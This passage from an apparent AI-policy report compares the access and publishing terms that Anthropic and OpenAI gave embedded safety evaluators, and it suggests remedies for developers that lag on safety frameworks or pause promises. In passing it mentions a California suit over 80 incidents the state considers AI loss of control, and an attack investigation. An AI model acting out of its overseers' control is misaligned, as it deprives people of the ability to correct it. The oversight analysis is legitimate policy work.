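Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six-person team has company computers and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

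But Anthropic doesn't offer these terms to everyone. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. That falls short of the editorial control that the open letter demands.

OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Some of the terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares three of the agreements, using Apollo's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

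| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected safety tests, records of earlier runs and safety documents |
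| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Redactions; nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions; no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's agreement still has useful protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo may say so publicly.

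Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it isn't a strong independent check on OpenAI.

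METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's own description of its access supports the article's main criticism.

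Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him and two other safety employees. He may resent the company, but he knows better than most people what outside investigators need.

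OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also plans a more complete assessment with Transluce in early 2027. Four months is a clear improvement on the six days that outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had on site. OpenAI's defence is reasonable for a pilot, but Altman had promised more than a pilot.

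Anthropic's promise is the most likely reason for Altman's, because he responded to it so directly. The reasons for OpenAI's November programme are harder to separate. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, but California also sued the company that week over 80 incidents that the state considers a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A competitor's example may strongly influence a public promise made within hours or days, while the contracts that follow depend on lawyers, politics and the evaluators' bargaining power.

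Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI don't appear to have announced embedded evaluators by early December, though their leaders backed the idea. Meta doesn't appear to have announced any either. Google, Meta and xAI did sign the accord, whose signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. That auditor needn't work inside the company or have anything like an employee's access.

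Even an evaluator with access to every document it wants could miss a serious danger. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered worse than a human researcher's. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research warns that test results may reveal little about a model outside the test's specific settings.

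### Which tool fits which laggard

The same company can keep one commitment and neglect another, so the table sorts each developer by the standard in question.

| Developer and standard | Kind of laggard | Tool that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: EU Code | Never joined | A law that applies without a signature |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek: Seoul commitments | Never joined | Outside tests, and a template that accepts evidence of compliance with Chinese rules |
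| Z.ai: Seoul commitments | Joined but didn't deliver | A worked example and a date |
| Mistral: Seoul commitments | Joined but didn't deliver | Publication as a condition of public contracts |
| xAI: its own framework | Delivered late, then released a model above its own limit | A penalty for the breach, with an outside check |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | Delivered in part | Written minimum terms |
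| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: promises to pause | Delivered, then backed out | A limit that also covers close rivals |

Z.ai answered the institute's survey, so it may be willing to write a framework if someone shows it an example that fits Chinese law. Offering help would also test whether Z.ai lacks the capacity to write one. If it accepts help and still publishes nothing, capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

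Mistral has had plenty of examples and reminders, so more would probably change little. It sells to governments and large companies, which could ask for a framework before signing a contract. The AI Office could also ask it to publish a summary where the Code requires one.

xAI needs a different remedy, because a better template would not have stopped it from releasing Grok Code Fast 1. California's law now lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, but it took effect after that release. Even now, xAI could argue that its limit had never covered coding models. An outside reviewer would have to settle what the limit covers before a model comes out.

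For OpenAI, a standard contract with evaluators would be more useful than another pledge. Evaluators could agree to refuse contracts that lack a common set of minimum terms, such as the right to interview staff privately, because an evaluator that refuses alone may be replaced by one with lower standards.

None of the softer tools would be enough to make companies keep their promises to pause. A reporting template would record that a company had withdrawn its promise, and a ranking could lower its grade, but neither would make up for the income it would lose by stopping while a competitor continued. Outside evaluators could address Karnofsky's concern about biased testing. Addressing Kaplan's concern requires limiting all the close rivals at once, through either a binding rule or an agreement whose members can check that the others have stopped.
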